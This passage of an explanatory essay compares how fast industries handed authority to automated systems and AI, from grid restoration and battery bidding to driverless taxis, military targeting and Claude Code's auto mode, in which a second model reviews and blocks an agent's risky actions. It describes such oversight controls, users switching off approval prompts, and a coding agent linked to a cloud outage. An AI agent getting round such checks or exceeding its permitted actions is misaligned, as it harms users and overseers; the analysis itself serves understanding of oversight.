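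How much better AI could shorten the delay depends on what causes it. Better software could plausibly shorten the three years that DTE's engineers are spending on correcting records. But it could not make faults happen more often, so utilities would still need years of real faults to test restoration software, unless regulators came to accept simulated ones as evidence. A more capable model would also still need legal permission, although it might help a company get it.

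Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the important limits lie outside the AI system, so improving its design would not remove them. For the same reason, they doubt that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would lead to superintelligence. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. By November 2026 they took that possibility seriously enough to put measuring recursive self-improvement first on the agenda of STABL, the research organisation that Kapoor and colleagues were founding.

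### Is electricity the right comparison?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, criticizes the choice of past cases. Its author thinks AI has more in common with search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread widely within years, than with electricity or personal computers. The author argues that earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI can do some of the thinking. The author adds that an argument from continuity would always predict that the next change will be no larger than earlier ones.

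The essay also argues that an institution's slow adoption of a technology is evidence about the institution, and not necessarily about the technology. Utilities were slow to approve very different technologies, from digital computers to restoration software, so something utilities have in common must explain at least part of the delay. Other institutions may not share it, which weakens any inference from utilities.

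According to the essay, AI already has access to consequential decisions, and the main example is the US military's wide use of it. Leaving out the military may be a serious gap in the normal-technology view, but military use does not contradict a forecast that excludes it. People who let AI answer their emails and text messages have fully delegated authority, since they don't read the replies before they are sent. Most of these messages matter little, but a few could commit someone to a contract or end a friendship.

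In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson accepts the slow forecast for jobs but worries more about danger (Thompson, 2026). In a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that their argument about slow organisations does not cover attackers, who need no organisation's approval to cause harm. They rely on stronger defences instead. Their argument has the same limit for delegation, because a criminal can let an AI agent act freely without anyone's approval, and so can many individuals with lawful aims.

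Others object to the word "normal". The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI systems that advise them. Executives who always followed the advice would rely on AI to run much of the company without formally delegating anything. People could keep formal control for decades, as the normal-technology view predicts, while losing much of their actual control.

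The two camps disagree less about the next few years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by people from both camps published in Asterisk in November 2025, says that industries will hand tasks to AI slowly, as they become convinced that it is reliable enough. It also says that AI should not yet have autonomous control of critical systems. The camps' forecasts diverge at "strong AGI", defined roughly as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys such a system within the decade.

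Part of the statement already looks dated. All its authors expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in geometry. If capabilities keep exceeding both camps' expectations, the two may not agree for long. For now, a utility that keeps AI in an advisory role is doing what both camps predicted and recommended.

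### What the adoption figures measure

The original essay cited a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Because most of them used it rarely, it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that a technology can have many users even when they use it very little.

Use of generative AI has grown since. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that by late 2024, 27% of employed respondents had used it for work in the previous week and 10% used it every workday. A year later, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, by the same economists, put overall use at 54.6% of adults aged 18 to 64, up ten percentage points in 12 months. In the second quarter of 2026, nearly four in ten employed adults had used it for work in the previous week, according to Poleg, who follows the same survey.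 The FRED Blog, from the St. Louis Fed's data service, reports that the share of working hours involving AI and the time it saves are also rising steadily.

AI use has spread to most occupations but remains limited within many of them. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% do at least half use it. AI use reaches half of the workers in less than 3% of individual tasks. In the underlying study, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that estimates of which jobs AI could help with explain only about half of the differences in AI use between workers, and that some people use it for far more tasks than others who do similar work.

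That unevenness supports the argument that capability alone does not determine adoption. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also supports it, comparing Europe with the United States and linking differences in use to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel (2026) sees an entirely ordinary pattern in which enthusiasts try a tool first and most people wait until they see it is useful.

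Critics have some fair complaints about these measurements. The AI Futures Project notes that an important decision may take only minutes, so hours of use are a poor measure of influence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a survey of adults leaves out companies that connect AI directly to their own software.

That last gap matters most for delegation. Suppose 1,000 employees of a retailer each spend an hour a week asking a chatbot for advice. A survey would count 1,000 users and 1,000 hours a week, although the chatbot had no authority. If the retailer instead lets an AI agent pay 1,000 refunds overnight, the survey might count no users and no hours, because nobody is using the agent while it works. A retailer that replaced the chatbot with the agent could therefore appear to be giving up AI when it was actually delegating authority to it.

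Better evidence would include counts of actions by type and by whether a person approved them. It would also need to include how much harm each action could do, because a million unapproved spelling corrections matter less than one unapproved switching order on a high-voltage line.

### A test of the inference

The value of the utilities' record as evidence depends on how much better one explanation predicts it than another. Consider two simple hypotheses. One is that institutions are slow to delegate authority everywhere. The other is that they are slow only where gatekeepers exist. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, says how far a new fact should shift someone between them:

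**new odds = old odds × (chance of the fact if slow everywhere ÷ chance of the fact if slow only with gatekeepers)**

Suppose someone starts with even odds between delegation being slow everywhere and being slow only with gatekeepers. If it is slow everywhere, the chance that utilities would be slow is perhaps 0.95. If it is slow only with gatekeepers, the chance is still about 0.90, because utilities have regulators, reliability standards and operators who must accept a new system. Observing that utilities are slow therefore changes the odds from 1 to 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability of "slow everywhere" from 50% to 51%.

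Now suppose the same person learns of a sector without gatekeepers that delegated authority quickly. That would be surprising if institutions are slow everywhere, so the person gives it a chance of 0.1 in that case. If gatekeepers cause the delay, the person gives it 0.6, but no higher, because even an unregulated company may wait if the machine is unreliable or saves little money. The odds of "slow everywhere" fall to 1.06 × 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.18, which is a probability of about 15%.

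| What the person has learned | Belief in "slow everywhere" |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Utilities were slow | 51% |
| Utilities were slow, and a sector without gatekeepers was fast | 15% |
| Utilities were slow, and a sector without gatekeepers was also slow | 70% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the likelihoods. Someone who thinks that even a generally slow world would contain many exceptions might raise the 0.1 to 0.3, and the fast sector would then lower belief only to about 35%. The utilities' record would still hardly matter. With the original numbers, it would take about 33 independent industries like the utilities to cancel out one fast sector without gatekeepers, and real industries are not independent, since many share regulators, suppliers and fears.

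The example is also weak evidence because of how people choose it. Utilities come up in arguments about AI partly because they are already known for caution. Someone who looks for a slow industry will almost certainly find one whether or not the slow-diffusion view is true, so finding one should barely change anyone's mind. A fairer method would choose industries before checking how quickly they delegated authority.

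Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is also more specific than "slow everywhere." They expect sectors to change at different speeds, and they treat consequential work separately. Fast delegation of low-stakes tasks would therefore be weaker evidence against their view than against the hypothesis in the example. Their view would be harder to defend if people quickly delegated dangerous tasks in an unregulated field.

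### Choosing the past cases

The record of many technologies is a better starting point than the record of one industry. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) estimates when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lags varied widely but were generally shorter for newer technologies.

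Applying the 45-year average to AI would therefore ignore the trend. But some of the shortening may come from the data, which end in the early 2000s. They cannot include a 40-year lag for a technology invented in 1980, because countries that take that long would not yet have adopted it. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. This gives some support to both sides of the argument about AI, because it suggests that access can spread much faster than it used to while deep use still takes decades.

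None of these lags measures delegation. A country counts as having adopted electricity once people there use it, no matter who operates the switches. The studies can help forecast when AI will reach a hospital or a bank, but not how long staff will keep approving what it does.

The AI Futures Project likens a lawyer's use of AI, in passing, to consulting a paralegal, which suggests a different comparison. Employers have routines for giving authority to new hires. A bank might let a new clerk approve small payments after a few weeks and larger ones after a year, while a manager checks a sample. If AI agents fit into routines like these, the history of hiring may predict delegation better than the history of electricity, and the delays could last months.

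The comparison with clerks has limits. An employer can dismiss or sue a clerk, and a clerk has a career to protect. Different clerks also make different mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake on the same day. An employer who trusted the model after checking a sample might face a much larger loss than they expected from the sample.

A forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing among the many plausible comparisons. The AI Futures Project illustrates this danger with the early weeks of Covid-19, when the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted people who extrapolated the growth in cases with people who trusted the base rate, meaning how rarely such outbreaks had become disasters. Base rates are usually the safer guide, but they were misleading in this case. They work best when the causes behind the past cases still apply, and anyone who uses them to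 forecast AI has to check whether those causes do.

The grid's record is more useful for that kind of check than as one more example of a slow industry, because comparisons within it can separate causes that the overall delay cannot. France automated voltage control early, under a single owner, which fits the idea that gatekeepers cause delay. Chattanooga's utility sped up so much after it received a grant that its staff could clearly adapt faster than its budget had allowed. NSTAR in Massachusetts suggests a different cause, because it already had the switches but still planned to give its operators time to accept automatic restoration. This is the slow organisational change that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and a company without a regulator might face it too.

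## Have other industries handed over authority faster?

Some industries moved much faster than utilities, and others were about as slow. Google let AI control the cooling of its data centres two years after introducing a version that only gave advice, and software now submits most of the revised price offers from Australia's batteries and renewable plants. Driverless taxis took eight years to go from supervised tests to regular trips with nobody at the wheel, and nine years later they serve only a small part of the United States.

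The cases below differ in four ways that could explain how quickly authority was handed over: whether an outsider has to consent first, how strong competition is, whether people can undo a mistake, and how soon they notice it.

### Cooling Google's data centres

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a data centre needs pumps, chillers and cooling towers to carry it away. In 2016 Google and its sister company DeepMind introduced an AI system that recommended settings for this equipment. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. By August 2018 a new version was changing the settings directly in several data centres. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, describe a closed loop that runs every five minutes:

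1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would change energy use.
3. The system discards actions in which it has little confidence, then picks those that should use the least energy within safety limits set by the operators.
4. It sends the instructions to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.

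The operators themselves suggested removing the approval step. They had learned useful things from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. At NSTAR in Massachusetts, by contrast, managers planned to give operators time to accept automatic restoration.

Operators kept the power to leave AI control at any time and return to conventional rules. Google also confined the system to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. When direct control began, cooling was 12% more efficient than before, and nine months later it was around 30% more efficient. Gasparik and colleagues attribute the gain to more data. The season may also have contributed, since the system had learned to exploit cold winter weather.

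Google gave a learned model control of heavy machinery in 2018, which most utilities still have not done. This counts against the view that institutions will let software control physical equipment only if engineers can read its rules. But Google owned the machinery and paid the electricity bill, so it received the whole benefit and needed no regulator's consent. It could also gather evidence quickly, since at one decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, the system would reach 3,000 trials in under 11 days.

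Competition explains little of how quickly Google handed over authority, because few customers choose a search engine based on how it cools its data centers. Google wanted to save energy, and its operators wanted less work.

### Batteries that bid for themselves

Battery bidding is closer to the utilities' own business. In Australia's National Electricity Market, the owners of power plants and batteries offer electricity at various prices, and every five minutes the market operator accepts the cheapest offers that meet demand. Owners can revise their offers during the day, which is called rebidding. Bidding is harder for a battery's owner than for a wind farm's, because energy the battery sells at midday is no longer available to sell in the evening.

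Software now makes most of these revisions. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) finds that auto-bidding accounts for the "vast majority" of rebids by renewable plants and batteries. It defines auto-bidding as the use of an algorithm to set at least part of a bid with little or no human intervention.

Wind and solar companies adopted bidding software early because their strategies were simple and they didn't want to pay for a trading floor. Batteries needed more sophisticated software. According to WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*, an article by a manager at the energy company Flow Power, every large battery in the market uses some form of bidding platform, and a battery without one would need a big team of traders to keep up. Tesla's product page *Autobidder* describes one such platform, which forecasts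 prices, places bids and dispatches the battery while a team of engineers monitors its performance.

Australia's first very large battery opened in 2017, so the change took less than a decade. Exact dates for when human approval ended are hard to find, but there is little sign that owners spent years using the software only for advice.

A battery owner who stops to read a bid may miss a valuable price spike. WattClarity puts the average earnings of a 100-megawatt battery at A$15 million in 2024. At full output, such a battery sells about 8.3 megawatt-hours in five minutes. If the price jumps to A$15,000 a megawatt-hour, those five minutes are worth A$125,000, or nearly 1% of the year's revenue. By comparison, selling at A$100 a megawatt-hour too low for five minutes on an ordinary afternoon costs about A$830.

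The Australian Energy Regulator issued non-binding guidance on automated bidding in August 2026, after the practice had begun. It does not ask for human approval of bids, but the owner remains liable for every bid, whoever wrote the software. The regulator treats an arrangement as higher-risk if the owner cannot verify or adjust bids before they reach the market. It would like records of the instructions and triggers behind each automated bid, and accepts automatic logs that capture them. It is stricter about its own AI tools, which it says in the same document make no decisions on its behalf.

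Collusion is the harder problem. Profit-seeking programs might learn to keep prices high without anyone agreeing to it, and because each bid could look reasonable on its own, it could take years to notice. A WattClarity article calls this unlikely in Australia, because battery owners impose their own limits and have different commercial aims, and a battery that undercut the others could profit. The writer works for a company in the market, but his argument is sensible.

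Software decides when many large batteries charge and discharge, while other companies on the same kind of grid still want an operator to approve reconnecting a street. The nature of electricity can't explain this difference. A bad bid loses money, usually for the company that chose the software, but a bad switching order can kill a line worker.

### Automated trading and its failures

Stock markets, the usual example of an industry that automated quickly, took decades to do so despite fierce competition. American traders were getting prices from computers in the early 1970s. Some firms let programs send orders by themselves in the 1980s, and by the late 2000s such programs accounted for more than half of the trading in American shares. Part of the delay came from the exchanges, where people traded face to face on a floor. A program could not act alone until the exchange accepted electronic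 orders, and the members who earned their living on the floor were reluctant to make that change.

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell about 9% below the previous day's close, much of it within minutes, then recovered most of the sudden drop in about 20 minutes. A joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the start of this "Flash Crash" to a fund company's program that was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster still. An automatic five-second pause in the futures market stopped the slide there.

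In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the circuit breakers introduced after the crash as an example of how society can regulate a new danger as it arises. These breakers automatically halt trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast. The SEC also made brokers check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. Neither measure brought back human approval of trades.

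Those checks did not prevent a large loss at Knight Capital, one of the largest brokers in American shares. Its engineers had to install new code on eight servers before 1 August 2012 and missed one. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a setting that controlled the new code also switched on a disused function on the eighth server. That function kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

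Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began sending faulty orders too. Knight needed rescue money within days, and a competitor took it over the following year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

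Knight's failure shows that financial errors can be expensive even though a firm can sell what it bought by mistake. A single wrong order usually costs little, but four million of them, all caused by the same fault, ruined the company. The rest of the industry still kept trading automatically, much as utilities gave machines more authority after a relay set off the 1965 blackout.

### Self-driving cars

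A self-driving car with a safety driver is on the fourth rung of the ladder, since it acts unless the person intervenes. Google began testing cars this way in 2009, in a project that later became the company Waymo. According to Waymo (2017), the project made its first trip on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat in 2015, taking Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, from a park to a doctor's office.

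Waymo began regular driving without a person at the wheel, as opposed to a single demonstration trip, in Arizona in mid-October 2017, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Waymo First to Put Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Roads*. It opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public three years later. Before that opening, only 5% to 10% of its rides in 2020 had been fully driverless, according to Waymo (2020), and those had carried a select group of riders who had signed confidentiality agreements.

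Waymo has since expanded much faster. Its driverless robotaxi service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California alone, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

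Waymo's remote staff still help its cars. They did so 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times for every 100 rides. A car may need help on its way to a passenger or more than once on a trip, so this does not mean that 96% of rides went without it. The rate per mile did not change from the previous quarter, which suggests that Waymo will need more remote staff as its cars drive more miles.

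Waymo has also taken authority back from its cars. In 2026 it stopped using freeways for more than two months, then gradually restored access from the end of July. Rides in California fell during the pause and reached a record afterward. An institution can withdraw part of a machine's authority without going back to human approval for everything, which makes delegating less risky in the first place.

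Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, shows how badly a company can fare after losing its regulator's trust. Smart Cities Dive reports that it began operating driverless cars in San Francisco in 2021 and charging passengers in 2022. On 2 October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian, who ended up trapped under a Cruise car. The car then pulled over, dragging the person about 20 feet and causing serious injuries.

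California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main grounds, that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The state still let Cruise test with a safety driver, so the suspension reduced the cars' authority without banning them. Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully to the federal regulator, according to *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024).

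GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. By then Cruise had more than $10 billion in operating losses on less than $500 million of revenue, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. GM blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash was only part of the reason. After the crash, GM had cut spending and Cruise had laid off about a quarter of its staff. Less than a month before GM's announcement, Waymo had opened its service to everyone in a large area of Los Angeles.

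Tesla is a good test of whether light regulation and an ambitious owner are enough to speed up the handover of authority. It began trials in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and began offering public rides without them in January 2026. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had planned to have 500 cars by the end of 2025. In June 2026 only about 20 were running unsupervised, according to *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper. Tesla had 17 known crashes in Austin between July 2025 and April 2026, all with a safety monitor on board, and two caused minor injuries. Musk said he was waiting for better software before expanding.

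On 3 September 2026 Tesla started commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a car without a permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla did not need federal approval of the design first. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit of that certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October NHTSA began evaluating a petition that alleges Tesla's taxis speed in school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). NHTSA has not decided whether the allegation justifies a full investigation.

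The Cybercab crashed eight times in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). That count is hard to judge without knowing how far the cars drove and how serious the crashes were. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter, but that figure includes every contact, however slight.

Deaths are rare, so their rate is even harder to measure. A company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer than one per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American average. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in one quarter, so at that pace it could drive 300 million in a little over two years. Tesla had reached one million unsupervised miles by September 2026, about 200 million behind Waymo, according to TechRadar's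 *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. A company with a large fleet gathers evidence much faster than a utility waiting for faults on its feeders, but it has to put many people at some risk.

Regulation probably explains some of the differences between places. Waymo opened its service to everyone in Phoenix four years before it did so in Los Angeles, and California requires permits that Arizona does not. But companies were also cautious where the state would have let them move faster. Waymo kept safety drivers in most of its Arizona cars for years, and Tesla has expanded slowly in Texas.

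### Social media feeds

Facebook introduced a feed in 2006 in which software chose what each user saw. Twitter and Instagram mostly showed the newest posts first until 2016, when their software began ranking posts too. None of these companies had a stage in which employees approved the software's choices. If a billion people each see 100 posts a day, the software makes 100 billion choices, and employees could check only a tiny sample.

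Facebook delegated the choice of posts quickly, but it is a poor comparison for a control room. Nobody there had been choosing posts for each user by hand, so no operator had to give up a job or accept a machine's judgement. Early protective relays were similar, since their main alternative was a fuse rather than an operator.

Engineers could learn within hours whether a change to the feed made people click more, but harm to a society might take years to appear and longer to trace to the feed. In 2018 Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. It hired more staff to review posts in Burmese and banned military officials, but its software continued to select what people saw. The European Union now requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, but nobody has to approve what the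 software selects.

### An eye exam without an eye doctor

In medicine, software advised doctors for a long time before regulators let it make decisions. From 1998, American radiologists could use programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, but a radiologist still read every image. In April 2018, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI device to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

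IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. According to the FDA, in a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the others. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, it would miss about 13 of them and unnecessarily refer about 90 of the others.

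Those errors are easier to accept because many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye exam, so the alternative is often no exam at all. The software also has very limited authority, since it cannot treat anyone and a specialist examines every patient it refers. A missed case is worse than an unnecessary referral because the patient may wait a year for another test.

The FDA's authorization removed a legal barrier but did not make the device common. A clinic still has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and get an insurer to pay. Most American eye exams still involve a clinician. The manufacturer has accepted liability for the software's mistakes, which gives doctors one less reason to insist on checking its results.

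### Maven and military targeting

In military targeting, mistakes can be irreversible and competitive pressure is extreme. The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to inform people by having AI identify objects in drone video. It grew into a system, now supplied by the software company Palantir, that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps staff find and prioritise targets.

In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The figure does not show how long anyone spent on each decision, because planners can prepare targets months ahead and many officers can work at once. But at that pace, the quality of the approvals matters at least as much as their existence.

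"Helped strike" also covers several roles. A system might provide information by finding a vehicle in a photograph, or make recommendations by ranking targets or suggesting a weapon. There is no public evidence that Maven launched an attack without a person's approval, so the available evidence shows rapid reliance on Maven but not delegation of the final decision.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir denies there is any evidence its software was at fault.

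Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The accounts can all be true. If a database still listed the school as a military site, software could have passed on the error unchanged and an officer could have approved the strike in good faith. Investigators would need to know what Maven displayed and recommended, and what the officer checked before approving, to settle the question.

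### Which factor best tracks speed?

The dates below are approximate, especially for the older cases.

| Case | Advice or supervised use | First action without approval | Wide automatic use | After a serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling | 2016 | By 2018 | Several data centres by 2018 | None reported |
| Battery bidding in Australia | No long advisory stage evident | Late 2010s | By 2026 | None reported; the regulator issued guidance anyway |
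| US share trading | 1970s | 1980s | 2000s | Automatic pauses and order checks |
| US driverless taxis | 2009 | 2015 for one trip, 2017 regularly | Not yet | California suspended Cruise's permits; Waymo expanded |
| Social media feeds | None | 2006 | 2010s | More human review of posts; ranking continued |
| AI screening of medical images | 1998 for mammograms | 2018 for diabetic eye disease | Not yet | None widely known |
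| US military targeting | 2017 | None known | None known | Pentagon findings unpublished by late November 2026 |

The conditions behind those dates are partly a matter of judgement.

| Case | Outside consent needed first | Competition | Undoing the worst mistake | Time to learn of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling | No | Weak | Usually possible | Minutes |
| Battery bidding in Australia | Not for each bid | Strong | Mostly a matter of money | Minutes; longer for collusion |
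| US share trading | Exchanges had to accept electronic orders | Strong | A matter of money, but it can ruin a firm | Seconds |
| US driverless taxis | Depends on the state | Strong | Impossible after a death | Immediate for a crash, years for the rate of deaths |
| Social media feeds | No | Strong | Partly possible | Hours for clicks, years for social harm |
| AI screening of medical images | Yes | Weak | Sometimes possible at the next exam | Up to a year |
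| US military targeting | Commanders only | Strong | Impossible | Slow and disputed |

The speed at which industries handed over authority correlates best with whether the worst mistake could be undone. Google's cooling and Australian battery bidding were handed over within a few years, and mistakes there mostly lost money or wasted energy. Taxis and medical screening took longer, and soldiers still formally approve attacks. Share trading fits the pattern less well because it took decades even though most errors cost little, but much of that time was spent building electronic exchanges.

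Competition alone is a poor predictor of how quickly an industry hands over authority. Google automated its chillers in two years, though it had little competitive reason to. Car companies spent billions of dollars competing with one another and still kept human drivers.

The need for outside consent predicts slow delegation better, but it is hard to separate from irreversible harm, because governments usually require consent where mistakes can kill. Driverless cars in Texas and Arizona offer the best chance to separate the two, because neither state had a demanding permit system. Companies there were still cautious, which suggests that the danger slowed them directly. Fast feedback is just as hard to isolate, since the cases where mistakes do the least harm are mostly those where people notice them soonest.

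Utilities' load-shedding relays are a clear exception to the pattern. They cut power without waiting for a person, even though customers can't get back the hours they lose, because waiting would have done even more harm.

Seven cases are too few to establish any of this, since four factors with two values each make 16 combinations. These cases were also easy to find because they had succeeded or failed in public. A different selection could weaken the pattern, particularly if it included dangerous products that companies automated quickly and quietly. Hindsight also affects the ratings. For example, before August 2012, a broker could reasonably have called a mistaken order easy to reverse.

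## How quickly have people handed authority to AI agents in software?

The best-documented coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, moved from user approval to automatic checks by default in about six months. In March 2026, it still asked the user by default before changing a file or running a command. By the end of September, on every plan and with few exceptions, new sessions started with an automatic check instead. Even before the default changed, many users had switched off the approval prompts, and a quarter of sessions started without them.

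Coding has most of the conditions under which other industries delegated authority quickly. Developers don't need a regulator's approval to let an agent run a command, and the companies that sell agents compete hard. Developers can usually restore an earlier version of their files, and automated tests reveal many mistakes within minutes.

### From a prompt for every command to an automatic check

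A developer gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer, for example to install software or test the result. Under the original default, it waited for approval before every edit and command. Anthropic concedes in its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that this made it impossible to start a large task and walk away. Some developers turned off the approval prompts with an option that has the word "dangerously" in its name.

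In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews Claude's actions so the user doesn't have to. It allows safe actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, Claude usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

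For most actions this is the top rung of the ladder, because Claude acts without waiting for a person's approval, though the user can watch and interrupt. American share trading is similar: brokers' systems check orders automatically, and nobody approves each trade. Claude Code still asks a person about certain dangerous deletions. If nobody answers within two minutes, it refuses the command, whereas a system on the fourth rung would run it.

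Anthropic introduced auto mode in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 23–27 March | Optional preview for companies on the Team plan |
| 18–22 May | Optional for individuals on the Pro plan |
| 1–5 June | Optional through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 28 September | Default for interactive sessions on every plan and cloud service |
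| 22 October | Anthropic announces that auto mode will become the default in most Claude apps the following week |

At first, an administrator had to approve Claude Code's auto mode before a team could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Less than five months later, in August, auto mode became the default for users on the same plan unless they or their administrator had chosen another setting. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed that this change took effect on the planned date.

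In August, auto mode was still optional on the Enterprise plan, to give administrators at large companies time to review it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is now the default there too for anyone who runs a recent version in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Administrators can choose another default or turn auto mode off. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start with manual approval, but their staff can switch to auto mode.

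Anthropic also reversed one of its changes. On 29 September it made auto mode the default for some unattended runs, in which another program starts Claude Code and nobody is at the keyboard. On 16 October it restored the manual default for them, according to its list of changes, which gives no reason. In such runs, the manual setting blocks any action that needs approval unless the owner has arranged for it in advance. Like Waymo when it withdrew from freeways, Anthropic could reduce its agent's authority and still keep the agent in use.

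Routine updates can also widen that authority. Since 9 November, add-ons that Claude writes for Claude Code can activate in auto mode without the user's approval. A developer who chose auto mode in August may therefore have delegated more authority by December without deciding to. An old protective relay, by contrast, keeps the same function until somebody changes its settings.

### Other companies' agents

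OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement. Osmani explains in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that in Auto-review mode, a separate reviewer agent makes the final decision on actions that go beyond the first agent's limits. Codex also has a Full Access mode, the counterpart of Claude Code's option to skip the prompts. Osmani thinks that in most software work, developers now hand over a limited task, stay nearby and judge the result by evidence such as automated tests.

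Despite competition, companies haven't always given agents more authority. Hall reports that OpenAI at one point withheld auto mode from the most powerful version of its GPT-5.6 model as an extra precaution. A more capable model may deserve more trust, but its mistakes can also do more damage.

Not all mistakes in software are easy to undo. Anthropic released Claude Code's auto mode shortly after news reports linked Amazon's coding agent to an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, according to Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions*. A developer can reverse a faulty change to a cloud service, but that doesn't restore the time customers lost.

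Nearly all the detailed figures on how people supervise coding agents come from Anthropic. Users of other agents may behave differently, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in people letting Claude do more.

### What users did under the old default

Anthropic had studied its users before it introduced auto mode, and it published the results in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* on 18 February 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. For products that other companies build on Claude, they took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the data, so they had Claude classify it.

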